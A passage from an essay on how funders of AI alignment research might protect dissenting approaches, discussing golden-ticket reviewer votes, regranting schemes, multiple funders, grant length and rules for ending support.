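Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer in one programme a decisive vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of a similar "golden ticket". They hope that a lone supporter has seen merit that the average score doesn't reflect.

Wang tested a version of this idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. Wang ranked them in several ways and compared how often the top papers in each ranking were later cited. When Wang selected 10% as many papers as the conference had accepted, those with the highest average scores did 6.6 percentile points better than a random draw. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random draw (1.1 points worse, with a 95% interval from 3.6 worse to 1.0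 better).

This is evidence against treating one high score as a sign of hidden quality, but it is weaker evidence on whether dissenters deserve support. Wang compared average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. The study could find no citation record for about 30% of the papers. Reviewers also weren't choosing how to use a single scarce vote, as they would with a real golden ticket. Colleagues may rarely cite good work on an approach they have abandoned, which is part of the problem that a funder of dissent is trying to solve.

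Alignment funders already let individuals make many funding decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which 13 "regrantors" gave away $2 million in 2025. Its best-known success is a $143,000 grant that four regrantors made in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. This grant shows that a few individuals can start something that a larger funder later wants to support. However, Manifund was raising money when it wrote this and chose its best examples, so they don't show how well the average grant turned out.

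Having several large funders could give dissenters some of the same protection. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that a grantee who depends on one funder can fail because of one programme officer's uncertain judgement. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars, who advises donors and runs a fund, admits a conflict of interest.

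Lewars also gives the main argument against relying on independent funders, which is that a harmful project needs only one enthusiast if any funder can act alone. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of backing a certain project. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is about 40%. This is true whether the project is a neglected good idea or a dangerous one. Independent funders therefore suit research whose failure would only waste money. Funders have more reason to consult one another before backing work that might speed up dangerous capabilities.

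### Who bears the risk

Dissenters' careers can suffer even when the community benefits from their work. Wu and O'Connor point out that people who spend years on a less promising approach are less likely to discover anything, and so less likely to get credit. They think it may be fair to compensate these researchers. Competition for credit already compensates them somewhat, but not much where colleagues disagree about what counts as a success.

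Small grants leave most of this risk with the researcher. The corrigibility fund expects to make grants of $5,000 to $35,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $35,000 pays for about nine weeks. Prizes shift more of the risk to the researcher, who has to pay for the work first and may get nothing. Harms argues that prizes reward finished work and can attract more effort per dollar. That may be true for people with another salary, but someone who needs an income will find it hard to stay on an unpopular approach in the hope of a prize.

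Longer grants would share the risk more fairly. Wu and O'Connor recommend them especially for laboratories that can't easily change direction because they depend on particular equipment or training. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. Wang also cites evidence that, when deciding whether to renew grants, the US National Institutes of Health tend to penalise researchers who have changed direction. Dissenters willing to give up a failing approach need the opposite treatment.

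Researchers can also lose support for reasons unrelated to their results. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Such a decision may be justified, but a dissenter with only one funder has little protection if it isn't.

The same dissent is riskier for some people than for others. Wu and O'Connor cite interviews in which academics of colour described colleagues devaluing their topics and methods. They recommend recruiting people from marginalised groups and promoting their work, partly because it is fair. Another reason, from Wu's model, is that the majority could benefit from what the ignored group had learned if it listened. People with different backgrounds may also suggest approaches that nobody else has considered, which funding reserved for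 known alternatives can't do. Some years ago, AE Studio, a software consultancy, sought new ideas more directly by offering small prizes for neglected alignment proposals. It planned to pursue some of them with its own profits, in case the dominant approaches were stuck at a local optimum.

Companies can read everyone else's research while keeping their own private. Wu and O'Connor's other main proposal is to require companies to share their findings after a set period. In alignment, this could help dissenters outside the companies, who may otherwise spend months repeating a test that a company has already done.

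### When to end support

A funder who never ended support would eventually be funding approaches that had failed. Some funders already pay in stages. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* allows later payments on longer grants to depend on progress. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing. An organisation can grow enough to meet hiring targets even if its approach doesn't work.

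"Progress" is also an awkward condition for unpopular research, because a careful test that counts against the approach is useful too. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* includes evidence of obstacles among the things Resolution hopes to find. A funder should pay for such results as readily as for successes, or researchers will have a reason to avoid them.

The earlier calculation suggests how much work a good stopping rule could save. On the harder problem, honest tests of a rival that is worse take an average of about 300 researcher-rounds to lower the majority's credence in it from 0.1 to 0.01. Four dissenters would reach that point after about 75 rounds, but without a stopping rule they would continue for all 200. If the funder stopped at 0.01, the chance of dropping a better approach through bad luck would be at most one in eleven.

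Such a rule also changes how many people to support. Testing a bad approach now takes about 300 researcher-rounds in total, however many people share the work. It is then better to have more people test an approach for a shorter time, because they would correct a wrong consensus sooner.

Real researchers can't read off a credence of 0.01, so a funder would need tests that people on both sides can apply. Support for an approach could end when any of these happens:

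- The tests produce a result that the approach's own supporters agreed beforehand would count against it.
- The researchers complete an agreed amount of work and the evidence has barely moved in either direction, which suggests that their tests can't answer the question.
- The majority takes up the approach, so that it no longer needs protection.

A team that hides results or refuses to correct errors should lose its grant sooner, but this is a reason to replace the team, not drop the approach.

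The money should then stay in the reserved pot and go to another disfavoured approach. That way, someone would always be testing an alternative, but no single alternative could keep the money for ever. Researchers would need perhaps a year's notice to find other work, since otherwise they would again be worse off for running a test that benefited everyone.

An approach that failed once may also be worth testing again after conditions change, as neural networks were. A team that loses support could publish its data and say what would have to change to justify another test. A small part of the funding could pay for occasional checks on whether those changes have happened.

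These rules fit experimental work better than theory. Someone developing a mathematical account of agents may be unable to name any result from the next five years that would count against it. A funder could instead ask for an intermediate result, such as a prediction about existing models or a theorem that other researchers use. If the theory concerns only systems that don't exist yet, the researcher may be unable to offer even that. The funder can then only decide how much the possibility is worth, set a time limit, and compare the work with other neglected theories when it expires.
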